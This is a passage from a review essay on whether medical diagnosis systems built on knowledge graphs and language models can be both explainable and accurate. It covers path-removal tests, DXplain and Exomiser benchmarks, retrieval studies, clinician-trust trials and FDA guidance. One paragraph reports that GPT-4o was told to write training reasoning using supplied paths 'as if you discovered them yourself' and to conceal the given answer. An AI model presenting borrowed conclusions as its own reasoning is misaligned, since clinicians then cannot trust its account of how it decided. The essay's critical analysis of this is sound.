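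Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025), in *KGRAG-Ex*, tested the parts of a path separately. They had a language model build a graph from medical articles, and another program find the shortest path between the terms in an exam question. Then they removed one node, link or longer stretch at a time and checked whether the answer changed. In their main example, a baby's kidneys did not form, which led to too little amniotic fluid and then to underdeveloped lungs. The question asks what doctors call such a pattern, and the right answer is a "sequence", a chain of abnormalities that starts from one cause.

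The graph connected the lung problem to the low fluid through a third condition, high blood pressure in the newborn's lungs, which the question didn't mention. The system wrongly answered "an association". When Balanos and colleagues removed the third condition, the answer changed to "a sequence". The explanation for users then named that condition as the most important one for answering the question. The explanation correctly identified what influenced the system, but the influence was harmful, and a user could easily mistake the explanation for medical reasoning. A developer who saw it would have found a fault worth fixing.

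This is the right kind of test for a medical graph, but the published totals don't show how often a path affects the answer. They only compare three types of removal with each other. On one exam data set, removing a longer stretch accounts for 57 of 128 examples, removing a node for 41 and removing a link for 30. When the system finds no path, it falls back on an ordinary text search, so there is no graph explanation to test.

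Text searches have similar problems. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), medical experts checked the passages that a search program had supplied to language models. Only 22 per cent of the top 16 passages were relevant, and less than half of the evidence the models selected was suitable. Some answers were less accurate and less complete than those given without the search. Graphs may do better because a short link between two items is easier to read than a passage, but a doctor can't assume that a source is relevant just because the system retrieved it.

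### What medical papers offer as proof

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Dialogue Generation via Intuitive-then-Analytical Differential Diagnosis*, say that part of their system, IADDx, gives a "faithful and plausible interpretation". (This is a third Xu, unconnected with KR-DS.) IADDx searches past cases and disease descriptions for up to 50 candidate diseases. It then takes the entries for these diseases from a graph of body systems, organs, diseases and symptoms, and a classifier decides which diseases to keep. In simplified form, the classifier gives disease $j$ the probability

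$$p_j = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{i,k} A_{ik} M_{kj}\Big)$$

$A_{ik}$ is the attention from part $i$ of the conversation to graph entry $k$, and $M_{kj}$ is how much that entry raises or lowers the score for the disease.

The formula partly supports the claim, because the patient's words can affect this step only by changing the weights on graph entries. Aglionby and Teufel recommend a similar restriction. But IADDx builds its displayed path from the entries with high attention and leaves out $M$. In an invented example, the entry for the stomach has an attention of 0.6 and an effect of 0.1 on the score for reflux disease, while acid reflux has an attention of 0.3 and an effect of 0.9. The stomach adds 0.06 to the score and acid reflux adds 0.27, but the stomach would look twice as important. Training also penalizes attention that departs from a pattern the designers want, which may make the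 path more convincing without making it a more accurate account of the decision.

The evidence for the interpretation is one worked example, in which a patient has pain in the upper abdomen and a burning feeling, and the path runs from the digestive system through the stomach and reflux disease to these symptoms. Three physicians rated the system's replies to 100 cases for fluency, medical accuracy and overall quality, but they did not rate its explanations. When Xu and colleagues replaced the graph classifier with a simple text-only one, the score for the list of diseases fell from 43.5 to 42.6 on one data set and from 50.2 to 49.5 on the other. So the graph was hardly needed for the diagnosis, although the full system may still have used it. To test the path, they could have removed the highlighted entries and checked whether the probability of reflux disease fell.

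In the disease-prediction study by Wang and colleagues, a professor of medicine and a medical student also training as a researcher compared the system's reasoning in 115 cases with that of the same language model before its training. They preferred the graph-guided reasoning in 96.5 per cent of cases for clarity, 94.8 per cent for its choice of evidence and 98.3 per cent for medical correctness.

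These ratings measure the explanations' plausibility, not their faithfulness. They also don't show whether the graph improved the explanations, because the comparison model was not trained for the task and was right in only 47 per cent of predictions, against 85 per cent for the model trained with the graph. The two raters knew what had happened to each patient, so they had reason to prefer the model that was usually right. They never saw explanations from a version trained without the graph, which was slightly more accurate (86 per cent) but somewhat worse at ranking patients by risk.

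How the model learned to explain itself is a further reason for caution. GPT-4o was given the correct outcome and the graph paths when it wrote the training examples. It was told to use the paths "as if you discovered them yourself" and to mention neither the supplied paths nor the supplied answer. The team kept only examples that ended with the correct outcome. The practice consultations of Won and colleagues hid the known diagnosis in much the same way. A model can learn good medical arguments from such text, but the text is not an example of honest reporting about where a conclusion came from.

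None of these experiments tested whether a path was faithful in a live consultation. Most used exam or general-knowledge questions, and Wang and colleagues used hospital codes. IADDx used recorded conversations, but its developers didn't test the path. In a consultation, the system must also interpret vague answers, and an early mistake can determine which part of the graph it uses later. The path shown at the end may then accurately describe the last step but omit the earlier turn at which the system stopped considering the right disease.

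### Errors in the graph

Even a faithful path will mislead a doctor if the graph is wrong. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues found that many medical graphs cover few diseases, draw on few sources and have poor records of where their facts came from. A link may be missing because nobody looked for it, and a disease outside the graph will never appear in a path. Treatment links go out of date quickly. A graph built from hospital records can also reproduce the habits of the doctors who wrote them. If they rarely ask one group of patients about a symptom, the graph will make that symptom look rare in that group.

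Language models now write many of the links, which makes graphs cheaper to build but less independent as a source. In IADDx, for example, GPT-type models generated the links between organs and diseases. Models that extract facts one disease at a time can also create several nodes for the same thing, so *Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (2025) adds a separate step to merge them. If a graph has one node for "stomach ache" and another for "abdominal pain", a patient's complaint may lead to only some of the relevant diseases. Checks on a diabetes graph in *GraphMERT* (2025) showed that a language model repeatedly wrote the same malformed links from different pieces of text, so developers should not treat repetition as confirmation that a link is correct.

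Some systems generate new links between medical facts while answering a question. The medical question-answering system in *ReGraM* (2026) relies only on the graph when it finds at least ten relevant facts. If it finds fewer, a language model generates hypothetical links between known items, and a review step flags any that appear false for correction. Unless the display marks these links as hypothetical, a doctor could mistake them for established facts.

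Supporters of graphs reply that people can at least find and correct these errors, which is a real advantage. Balanos and colleagues store the source document with every link, so a doctor who doubts a link can check its source. Some precision-medicine graphs also record the strength of the evidence.

But the correction helps the patient only if the system uses the corrected link. In the experiments of Raman and colleagues, changing every link for OpenBookQA would have made almost no difference to accuracy. A language model that may use its own knowledge can also keep giving the old advice after someone has corrected the graph. A developer should therefore rerun affected cases after each edit to check that the correction has taken effect. If the system depends on the graph, the developer also has to control who can edit it, because the models in Canedo's study gave no warning when their facts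 were wrong.

### Ranking designs by the graph's part in the decision

The table orders the designs by how much of the decision the graph determines, from most to least. This order reflects what a path can explain and does not rank the systems by accuracy.

| Role of the graph | Example | What its links can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the numbers for the diagnosis | The Bayesian network in BR-Agent | The calculation of each disease's probability |
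| Chooses questions and rules out diseases | The 2026 framework for ambiguous health queries | Why the system asked a question or dropped a disease |
| Supplies the entries that a learned classifier weighs | IADDx | What the classifier could consider, but not how much each entry counted |
| Supplies the only facts a language model may use | The strict mode of *ReGraM* | The likely basis of the answer, if the model obeys |
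| Adds a score to learned scores | KR-DS | One part of the total |
| Supplies facts that a language model may combine with its own | The system of Won and colleagues | Where to check a claim |
| Checks the reasoning after the answer | VeriLLMed | Whether a claim has support, but not what caused the answer |

The middle of the order is debatable. A strict instruction ranks above KR-DS because Canedo's models relied heavily on their facts when given such an instruction. However, a model may not follow its instruction, whereas KR-DS always adds its graph score. *MedKGI*, which limits its reasoning with a graph and chooses questions by information gain, belongs near the framework in the second row.

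A system can also use its graph differently at different stages. In the framework for ambiguous health queries, the doctor can accept the graph's links as the reason the system asked about fever. But a language model writes the final ranking, so someone would have to remove the links and rerun the ranking to learn whether they are also why appendicitis ranked first.

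## Whether explainable systems are less accurate

A graph path explains a diagnosis only to the extent that the graph determined it, so a developer who wants better explanations has to let the graph determine more of the diagnosis. Many people expect this to reduce accuracy. Rudin calls that expectation a myth for structured data, but only tests on diagnostic tasks can show whether it is also wrong in medicine.

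To state the claim precisely, take one task, such as naming a disease from a patient's symptoms. Let $A_{\text{all}}$ be the accuracy of the best system anyone could build for the task, and $A_{\text{exp}}$ the accuracy of the best one that meets a stated requirement for being explainable. Then:

$$\text{cost of explainability} = A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{exp}}$$

Requiring a system to be explainable can't raise the best achievable accuracy, because explainable systems are a subset of all systems. People who claim there is a trade-off believe the requirement lowers accuracy enough to matter to patients. Researchers can't measure this loss directly, since they can only compare programs that exist. If an opaque program is more accurate than an explainable one, the explainable one may be older or have had less money spent on it.

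The best evidence would come from comparing two systems that differ only in their explicit medical knowledge. They would use the same language model, if any, and diagnose the same patients from the same information. The cases would be new to both systems, and researchers would use the same rules to judge whether each answer was correct.

The loss of accuracy also depends on what kind of explanation is required. A system whose whole calculation a doctor could redo is much harder to build than one that gives her sources to check, so the first requirement could reduce accuracy a lot and the second not at all.

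### DXplain against ChatGPT and Gemini

DXplain, a program from the 1980s, lists the findings behind each of its suggestions and shows which further findings would strengthen a suggestion. It now covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings.

Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared DXplain with GPT-4 (in ChatGPT) and Gemini 1.5. They work at Massachusetts General Hospital, where DXplain was born, so they had an interest in the result. They used 36 difficult cases that three academic medical centres had based on real patients. The cases were more than 20 years old and apparently unpublished, so the language models are unlikely to have learned the answers in training. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses:

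| Cases with the correct diagnosis | DXplain | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the list, no laboratory results | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| Anywhere on the list, with laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| In the top five, no laboratory results | 28% | 19% | 28% |
| In the top five, with laboratory results | 39% | 36% | 22% |

None of the differences between DXplain and the language models was statistically significant. DXplain's 56 per cent is 20 cases, five more than ChatGPT's total. With such a small sample, its true rate could be from about 40 to 70 per cent. The results give no sign that the explainable program was less accurate, but they can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

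The systems also received the cases in different forms. ChatGPT and Gemini read the text as written, while DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary. Three doctors therefore marked the findings in each case, and two members of the DXplain team, who didn't know the diagnoses, translated every finding that at least two of the doctors had marked. DXplain benefited from this careful reading but lost some detail, because it records laboratory values only in categories such as high or normal. A dialogue system has to interpret a patient's own words, such as "my belly feels weird", without this help, so the study compares how well the systems diagnose once someone has understood the patient. It also doesn't test how DXplain handles diseases missing from its knowledge base, which contained all 36 diagnoses.

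DXplain missed the diagnosis in nine cases, and Feldman and colleagues could trace some of the misses to single entries. In a case of cryoglobulinaemia, in which proteins in the blood clump together in the cold, the disease's profile lacked one of the patient's findings, an abnormal antibody called IgM kappa monoclonal protein. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, DXplain ranked the diagnosis too low because it gave too much weight to the three-week duration of the patient's chest pain.

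Other misses did not come from a single faulty entry. DXplain ranks common diseases above rare ones when a patient has only nonspecific findings, such as fever and anaemia, so it missed several rare diseases. It also missed a bleed around the brain in a patient who had no classic signs and whose notes recorded that a scan had shown no such bleed.

The developers can repair each of the first two faults by editing one entry. A single accuracy score does not measure how easily DXplain can be repaired, which could matter a good deal to a hospital that plans to use a system for years.

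The programs also tended to miss different cases. ChatGPT or Gemini listed the correct diagnosis in six of the nine cases that DXplain missed, so the three programs together found it in 33 of the 36 cases. But a doctor would have had to read up to 75 suggestions per case to get that combined result.

### Exomiser and the problem of shared sources

Doctors who suspect a rare genetic disease often describe the patient in terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs, symptoms and test abnormalities. Exomiser, a program that many diagnostic laboratories use, compares these terms with stored disease profiles and ranks the matches. Doctors can see which terms support each candidate disease.

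*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) compared Exomiser with seven language models on the same 5,213 published cases, covering 378 diseases. Exomiser ranked the correct disease first in 35.5 per cent of cases, and the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 23.6 per cent. Exomiser's lead was larger when the correct disease only had to appear in the top ten (58.5 per cent against 36.8 per cent). The automated scoring accepted the general name of a disease without the exact genetic subtype, so the language models weren't penalised for omitting genetic details they couldn't have determined.

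All the systems received the same findings, but in a form that suited Exomiser. The language models received a template with the patient's sex and age and a list of HPO terms, about 16 per case. The case collection doesn't include the original descriptions, so Reese's team couldn't test whether the models would have done better with ordinary clinical prose.

A later study suggests that language models diagnose more accurately from the full record than from HPO terms alone. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built RaDaR, an open language model with 32 billion weights, further trained on rare diseases. (This is not the Chen who led the work on DiagnosisGPT.) At three Chinese hospitals, RaDaR's top-5 accuracy was between 67 and 84 per cent with the full record, and between 29 and 56 per cent with only HPO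 terms. Some of this loss came from the software that extracted the terms. Experts prepared the terms in Reese's cases by hand, so the loss in that test was probably smaller, but a language model in a clinic would still have the whole record to read.

Exomiser probably also benefited from the way curators build the disease profiles. If a paper describes a patient with a rare syndrome and an unusual finding, curators add the finding to the syndrome's profile and the patient to the collection of test cases. Exomiser then compares the patient with a profile based partly on that same patient.

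Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, measured the effect on a newer version of the collection that Reese's team used. In 74.6 per cent of cases, at least one entry in the correct disease's profile cited the paper the case came from. In 19.6 per cent, the entire profile depended on that paper. The team deleted every entry whose only source was that paper and reran Phenomizer and LIRICAL, two programs of the same type as Exomiser. Phenomizer had ranked the correct disease first in 44.8 per cent of cases, and this fell to 12.2 per cent. LIRICAL's share fell from 48.7 to 17.2 per cent. When the team deleted similar entries from other papers as a check, Phenomizer's accuracy hardly changed.

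Jiang's team didn't test Exomiser, but its 35.5 per cent is probably too high for the same reason. The correction may be too harsh. If a paper describes five patients, the other four give doctors real information about the fifth, which the correction also removes. In 135 cases whose paper supplied only one patient to the collection, Phenomizer's score fell less steeply, from 55.6 to 34.8 per cent. The language models may also have been trained on these papers, which the study didn't check.

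On the corrected test, eight open language models ranked the right disease first in 2.0 to 17.9 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, did so in 16.6 per cent. The explainable programs no longer had a clear lead. They may still lead in genetic clinics, where doctors can also give Exomiser the patient's DNA sequence. Reese and colleagues gave no genetic data to any system in their own comparison, but they cite a study of 4,877 patients in which Exomiser, given the DNA sequence, ranked the correct gene first 82.6 per cent of the time.

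### Newer models with and without medical databases

The scores of o1-preview, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 are out of date, since all three models were released in 2024 or earlier. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test with a recent model. In its system, liteOdyssey, GPT-5.4 follows a written diagnostic procedure and looks up evidence in public databases of genes, diseases and medical papers. The steps are to form a first impression, find candidate genes, collect evidence for and against each disease, search again if something remains unexplained, and compare the leading diagnosis with rarer diseases that might fit better.

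Clinicians refined this procedure on 50 cases. One language model followed it, another criticised the result and proposed changes, and an expert decided which to accept. Nguyen's team then measured what each part contributed, using the same model throughout. The table gives the share of cases with the correct disease in first place:

| What GPT-5.4 had | LIRICAL cases (370) | Poorly indexed diseases (150) | Wider collection (573) |
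|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's features only | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| Better instructions | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| The same instructions and databases | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| The full procedure and its tools | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

In this test, explicit knowledge made a strong model much more accurate, while better instructions made little difference. Access to the databases added 8 to 39 percentage points, and the full procedure added another 8 to 30.

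However, liteOdyssey meets only a modest requirement for explainability. A doctor can read the procedure and look up the evidence, but the language model still weighs that evidence, and its written explanation may not reflect how it did so. The size of the gain is also doubtful. The cases come from published papers, so a search could lead the model to the paper about the same patient, or to a database entry based on that paper.

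The system's results on patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network are a better guide. This American programme takes people whom ordinary investigations have failed to diagnose, and it had eventually diagnosed all 515 patients in the test. GPT-5.3 ranked the correct disease first for 16.7 per cent of them by itself and for 20.4 per cent with the databases and an adapted procedure, a gain of 3.7 points compared with about 33 points across all the public cases. These patients were harder to diagnose and the model was slightly older, but a search was also less likely to turn up a paper about the same patient. Physicians who didn't know which system had produced each answer also preferred the full system.

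DeepRare, another system built around a language model, searches medical databases and past cases. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), it covers 3,134 diseases, and specialists who checked its references in 180 cases gave them an average accuracy score of 95.4 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues report that, on the LIRICAL cases, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first 39.5 per cent of the time without its bank of 67,795 solved cases and 51.6 to 56.0 per cent with it. GPT-5.4 alone scored 35.1 per cent under similar scoring. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) also attributes its system's lead over GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on rare diseases to retrieved cases. Retrieving cases makes these systems more accurate and also gives doctors a source they can check against their own patients.

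The comparison least favourable to explicit knowledge is between DeepRare and RaDaR, which consults no database when it makes a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues ran both on records from three hospitals and counted how often the correct disease was in the top five. (The DeepRare figures follow from the gaps they report.)

| Hospital | RaDaR, full record | RaDaR, HPO terms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
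| Peking Union | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

RaDaR led DeepRare, which provides references, by 21 to 35 points. But when RaDaR also had to work from HPO terms, DeepRare did better at two of the three hospitals. Chen's team attributes part of the gap to errors and lost information when a record is turned into such terms. DeepRare was also at a disadvantage because one of its search tools was offline and the team had only part of its case bank. Converting the record into a fixed vocabulary therefore seems to have reduced accuracy more than using explicit knowledge did.

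On Reese's 5,213 cases, RaDaR ranked the correct disease in its top five 48.2 per cent of the time, the best result of the systems that Chen's team tested, including Exomiser. That lead may depend on how the answers were scored. In Reese's own test, Exomiser ranked the correct disease in its top three in 46.3 per cent of cases and in its top ten in 58.5 per cent, so its top-five accuracy was between those figures and may have been higher than RaDaR's.

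### When looked-up knowledge helps a strong model

Retrieval, which means looking up text and giving it to the model with the question, helps much less on medical exam questions than on rare diseases. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion weights on ten sets of medical questions. They used four search methods and four collections of text, and retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points.

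Retrieval sometimes reduced accuracy. Across three sets of multiple-choice questions, the larger Llama 3.1 model averaged 86.4 per cent without retrieval. With retrieval, its average ranged from 82.3 to 86.9 per cent, depending on the collection. It averaged 86.5 per cent with passages from Yahoo Answers, a website where anyone could answer questions, and 83.6 per cent with medical textbooks. The smaller Llama model did worse with every collection than without retrieval. Nourbakhsh's team concludes that the models make poor use of what they retrieve.

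The main exception was a set of questions that experts had based on papers in PubMed, the index of medical research. When the models could search PubMed abstracts, their answers came noticeably closer to the experts' wording. Like a knowledge graph, retrieval evidently helps when it supplies an answer that the model doesn't already know. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) similarly reports that, in daily use of the QuarkMed medical model, retrieval helps most with rarely mentioned subjects and recent changes to safety warnings.

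A model that knows more should therefore gain less. Nguyen's results give this some support. When the task was to rank the gene responsible for the disease, the full system raised GPT-5.4's score from 19.2 to 61.2 per cent, and that of a much smaller Qwen model from 8.4 to 60.0 per cent. The stronger model gained about 10 points less, but it gained 42 points, so strong models still need to look up a lot about rare diseases. These studies don't show how quickly the benefit will shrink, because none of them tested several generations of one developer's models.

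An explainable program can also lower the accuracy of a strong model. Jiang and colleagues had Phenomizer and a language model each rank the possible diseases, then combined the two lists. In their main test, each disease $d$ received the score:

$$s(d) = \frac{w_P}{\text{rank}_P(d)} + \frac{w_L}{\text{rank}_L(d)}$$

The ranks are the disease's positions on Phenomizer's list ($P$) and the language model's list ($L$), and a disease missing from a list gets no points from it. A small neural network sets the weights $w_P$ and $w_L$, which add up to 1, for each patient. If both weights are 0.5, a disease that Phenomizer ranks first and the language model doesn't list scores 0.5. A disease that Phenomizer ranks fourth and the language model ranks first scores 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625, so it ranks higher.

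On the corrected test, combining Phenomizer with a language model beat either one alone for all eight open models. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the combination reached 21.8 per cent, against 16.6 for DeepSeek alone and 12.2 for Phenomizer. But on 624 patients with metabolic diseases, merging Phenomizer's list with that of the strongest language model, MedGemma-27B, lowered accuracy from 46.0 to 41.8 per cent. Phenomizer alone ranked the correct disease first in 15.5 per cent of these cases.

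Nine out of ten correct combined diagnoses on the main test were also among Phenomizer's top 100, so a doctor could see which of the patient's findings matched the disease. She couldn't see why the neural network had given more weight to one list than the other. But she could treat a disease's absence from Phenomizer's top 100 as a warning. When the combination moved a disease up to first place from between second and tenth on Phenomizer's list, it was right 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10.3 per cent when the disease came from outside the top 100.

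### Accuracy and the quality of written explanations

When developers ask only for a written explanation that experts would accept, accuracy and the quality of explanations tend to improve together. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, had GPT-4 propose diagnoses, recall the typical symptoms of each, compare these with the patient's and reconsider the weak candidates. This method raised diagnostic accuracy from 47.2 per cent, for the best simpler method in the main results, to 53.3 per cent, and raised the share of the experts' reasons that the explanations matched from 33.4 to 44.6 per cent.

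In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) report training four open models on hospital notes annotated with explicit diagnostic criteria. Before this training, the models were right in only about a fifth of cases. Training raised their accuracy by more than two-thirds and their explanation scores by a quarter or more. Accuracy also rose, though by less, on diseases absent from the training notes.

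Both teams scored explanations by comparing them with what experts had written or by asking clinicians to rate them. The results show that a model can become more accurate while its explanations become more plausible, which is unsurprising when the same medical knowledge serves both purposes. They don't show how much accuracy a model would lose if its explanations had to be faithful. The better evidence on that question still comes from work on general-knowledge questions. Aglionby and Teufel's model lost most of its accuracy when they forced it to rely on its graph, but Zhai and Zubiaga largely avoided such a loss with a different training method.

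### The verdict for each kind of task

For narrow diagnosis, with a dozen or fewer diseases and a list of symptoms, nobody has shown a trade-off between explainability and accuracy. The most controlled evidence comes from BR-Agent, which became much less accurate when its developers replaced its readable parts with an ordinary neural network. A data-driven model later scored about eight points higher than BR-Agent on the same twelve diseases, but the difference may reflect three more years of progress rather than accuracy lost by making BR-Agent readable.

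In rare disease, there is no sign that a system has to be less accurate to give a doctor sources she can check. The same language model became more accurate when it could consult databases, even with patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. But a doctor who wants a ranking she could recalculate herself probably has to give up some accuracy. On the corrected test, Phenomizer was about 10 points less accurate than the combination of Phenomizer and DeepSeek, and LIRICAL was about 5 points less accurate. The true difference may be smaller, since the correction may have removed too much from the explainable programs.

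The trade-off between explainability and accuracy has not been tested in open consultations. The trials of AMIE included no system whose calculations a person could read. Won and colleagues found that a graph made a language model more accurate with simulated patients, but the language model still made the final choice. A proper test would have one language model interview every patient and record the findings. The same model would then make one diagnosis from those findings, and a readable program such as DXplain would make another. This test requires a reliable way to translate patients' words into the program's vocabulary, which has been lacking. Feldman and colleagues report preliminary work suggesting that a language model can now do this for DXplain.

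## What doctors, patients and regulators need before relying on a system

Even the most accurate systems put the wrong disease first for many patients, so a doctor has to decide when to follow them. Explanations help with this only if they lead people to follow the system's good advice more often and its bad advice less often. Developers often report that people trust a system more when it explains itself, but greater trust alone doesn't show that the explanations help.

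Suppose a doctor makes her own diagnosis, sees the system's, and then either keeps hers or switches. Switching changes her accuracy only when exactly one of the two diagnoses is right:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = p\,g - q\,b$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases in which only the system is right, and $g$ is how often she switches in those cases. Likewise, $q$ is the share in which only she is right, and $b$ is how often she switches then. A useful explanation raises $g$ and lowers $b$.

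As an invented example, let $p$ be 20 per cent and $q$ 5 per cent, and let her switch half the time in both situations. The system then adds 7.5 percentage points to her accuracy. A persuasive explanation that makes her switch 80 per cent of the time in both situations would increase the gain to 12 points. This would look like a success in a trial, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the system moved to a clinic where $p$ and $q$ were reversed, her accuracy would fall by 7.5 points without the explanation and 12 points with it. A trial therefore has to include wrong advice and report the switching rates for right and wrong advice separately.

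### Explanations that did not expose a biased model

The best-known experiment of this kind, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), predates the use of chatbots in clinics. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of real patients with respiratory failure and saw an AI model's diagnoses. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images showing what the model had responded to.

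Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used a normal model with explanations. When the researchers deliberately biased the model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not prevent the drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This gave the clinicians the information they needed to reject the advice, but their accuracy did not recover.

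An explanation that correctly points to the cause of an error may not protect the patient, because the clinician also has to notice that the cause is medically irrelevant and act on it. The result may not apply to medical dialogue systems, since a link in a graph or a sentence of reasoning is easier to read than a highlighted image.

### Doctors working with language models

Trials that give doctors a language model have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, summarises three randomised trials. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with their usual resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2025 trial by Goh's group, GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care but made them slower. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors'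 diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the later trials. A doctor who could reliably tell good advice from bad would beat both her own unaided score and the system's. Both trials compared doctors with and without AI, so they can't show whether the AI's explanations helped or hindered. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

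The reasoning a model shows seems to influence how willing physicians are to rely on its answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, a 2026 study, physicians ranked several models' reasoning and then said how willing they would be to rely on each final answer. They preferred the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which could use tools, in 265 cases, and ranked its answer first in 58 per cent of them. In the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning as circular or invented, they ranked its answer first only once.

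But the physicians' willingness to rely on an answer was a poor guide to whether it was correct. They trusted some wrong answers and distrusted some correct ones. Both mistakes were more common with a reasoning model that did not use tools (67 cases of misplaced trust and 37 of misplaced distrust).

### What happened when doctors could check citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both kinds of switching directly. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to what it finds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, marked whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

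The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But the published counts imply that CORA's own answer was right in about 87 per cent of these decisions, so a physician who always copied it would have done better than the average physician who used her judgement.

The results look different when divided by whether the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer:

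| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Only CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Only physician right: physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Both $g$ and $b$ were much higher when a source seemed to support the answer. The physicians followed supported advice 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 65 per cent of the time when it was wrong, a difference of 12 points. With unsupported advice the difference was 26 points, but the physicians ignored two-thirds of the corrections they needed.

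Checking the sources still helped. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought the sources supported CORA's answer, it was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent when they did not. The other 7.1 per cent of supported answers are dangerous because a source can be genuine and appear to fit even when the answer is wrong for the patient.

The study doesn't prove that citations caused the switching, because every physician saw them. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the source. The most worrying figure, 15 of 23, is also imprecise. In that situation, 35 per cent of physicians kept their right answer, with a 95 per cent interval from 17 to 53 per cent. The study also required physicians to judge every source, which a busy doctor might not do.

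None of these experiments compared doctors given a graph path with doctors given a chain of thought. Researchers could make this comparison by attaching each kind of explanation to the same diagnoses, some of them wrong, and measuring $g$ and $b$ for each. They could test a confidence score in the same way. A score can help only if it tends to be higher when the system is right, and AMIE's score did not in the Boston study.

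### Patients who bring their own theory

Patients are usually less able than doctors to check a diagnosis. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, lay people trusted three models almost equally, even though doctors rated one as clearly more accurate.

Patients also influence the advice they receive. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* describes a test of six models on 1,273 exam cases. The models' accuracy differed by no more than six percentage points between questioning a simulated patient and receiving the whole case at once. All six were markedly less accurate when the simulated patients reasoned in biased ways.

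No real people took part, so the test doesn't show how patients respond to a chatbot's explanations. But it suggests that even a faithful explanation could mislead them. If a patient with appendicitis blames bad food and mentions only what fits that theory, the model may suggest food poisoning and accurately give the meal as its reason. Asking where the pain is would protect this patient better than explaining the wrong diagnosis more clearly.

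### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, so the maker may need clearance or approval before selling it. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria. The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets those criteria.

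To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing her judgement. Finally, it must enable her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers:

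- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- identify the information it needs and how to obtain it;
- describe in plain language how it works, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies;
- show the relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing.

A list of possible diagnoses based on a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can qualify if a professional reviews and finalises it. A dialogue system that interviews the patient but reports only to the doctor could qualify on the same basis.

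Two of the FDA's examples of failure are programs that show doctors too little. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram but doesn't disclose which information from the record it considers or which variables most influenced its suggestions. The other ranks treatments for depression using published studies but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. Citing a paper alone would therefore not be enough, and neither would an explanation that omitted a referral letter that had influenced the diagnosis.

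The FDA also does not accept that a doctor can independently review advice meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision, because urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, however well its output is explained. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still didn't say when a decision counts as time-critical, so the developer of a system that might identify appendicitis can't be sure whether the limit applies.

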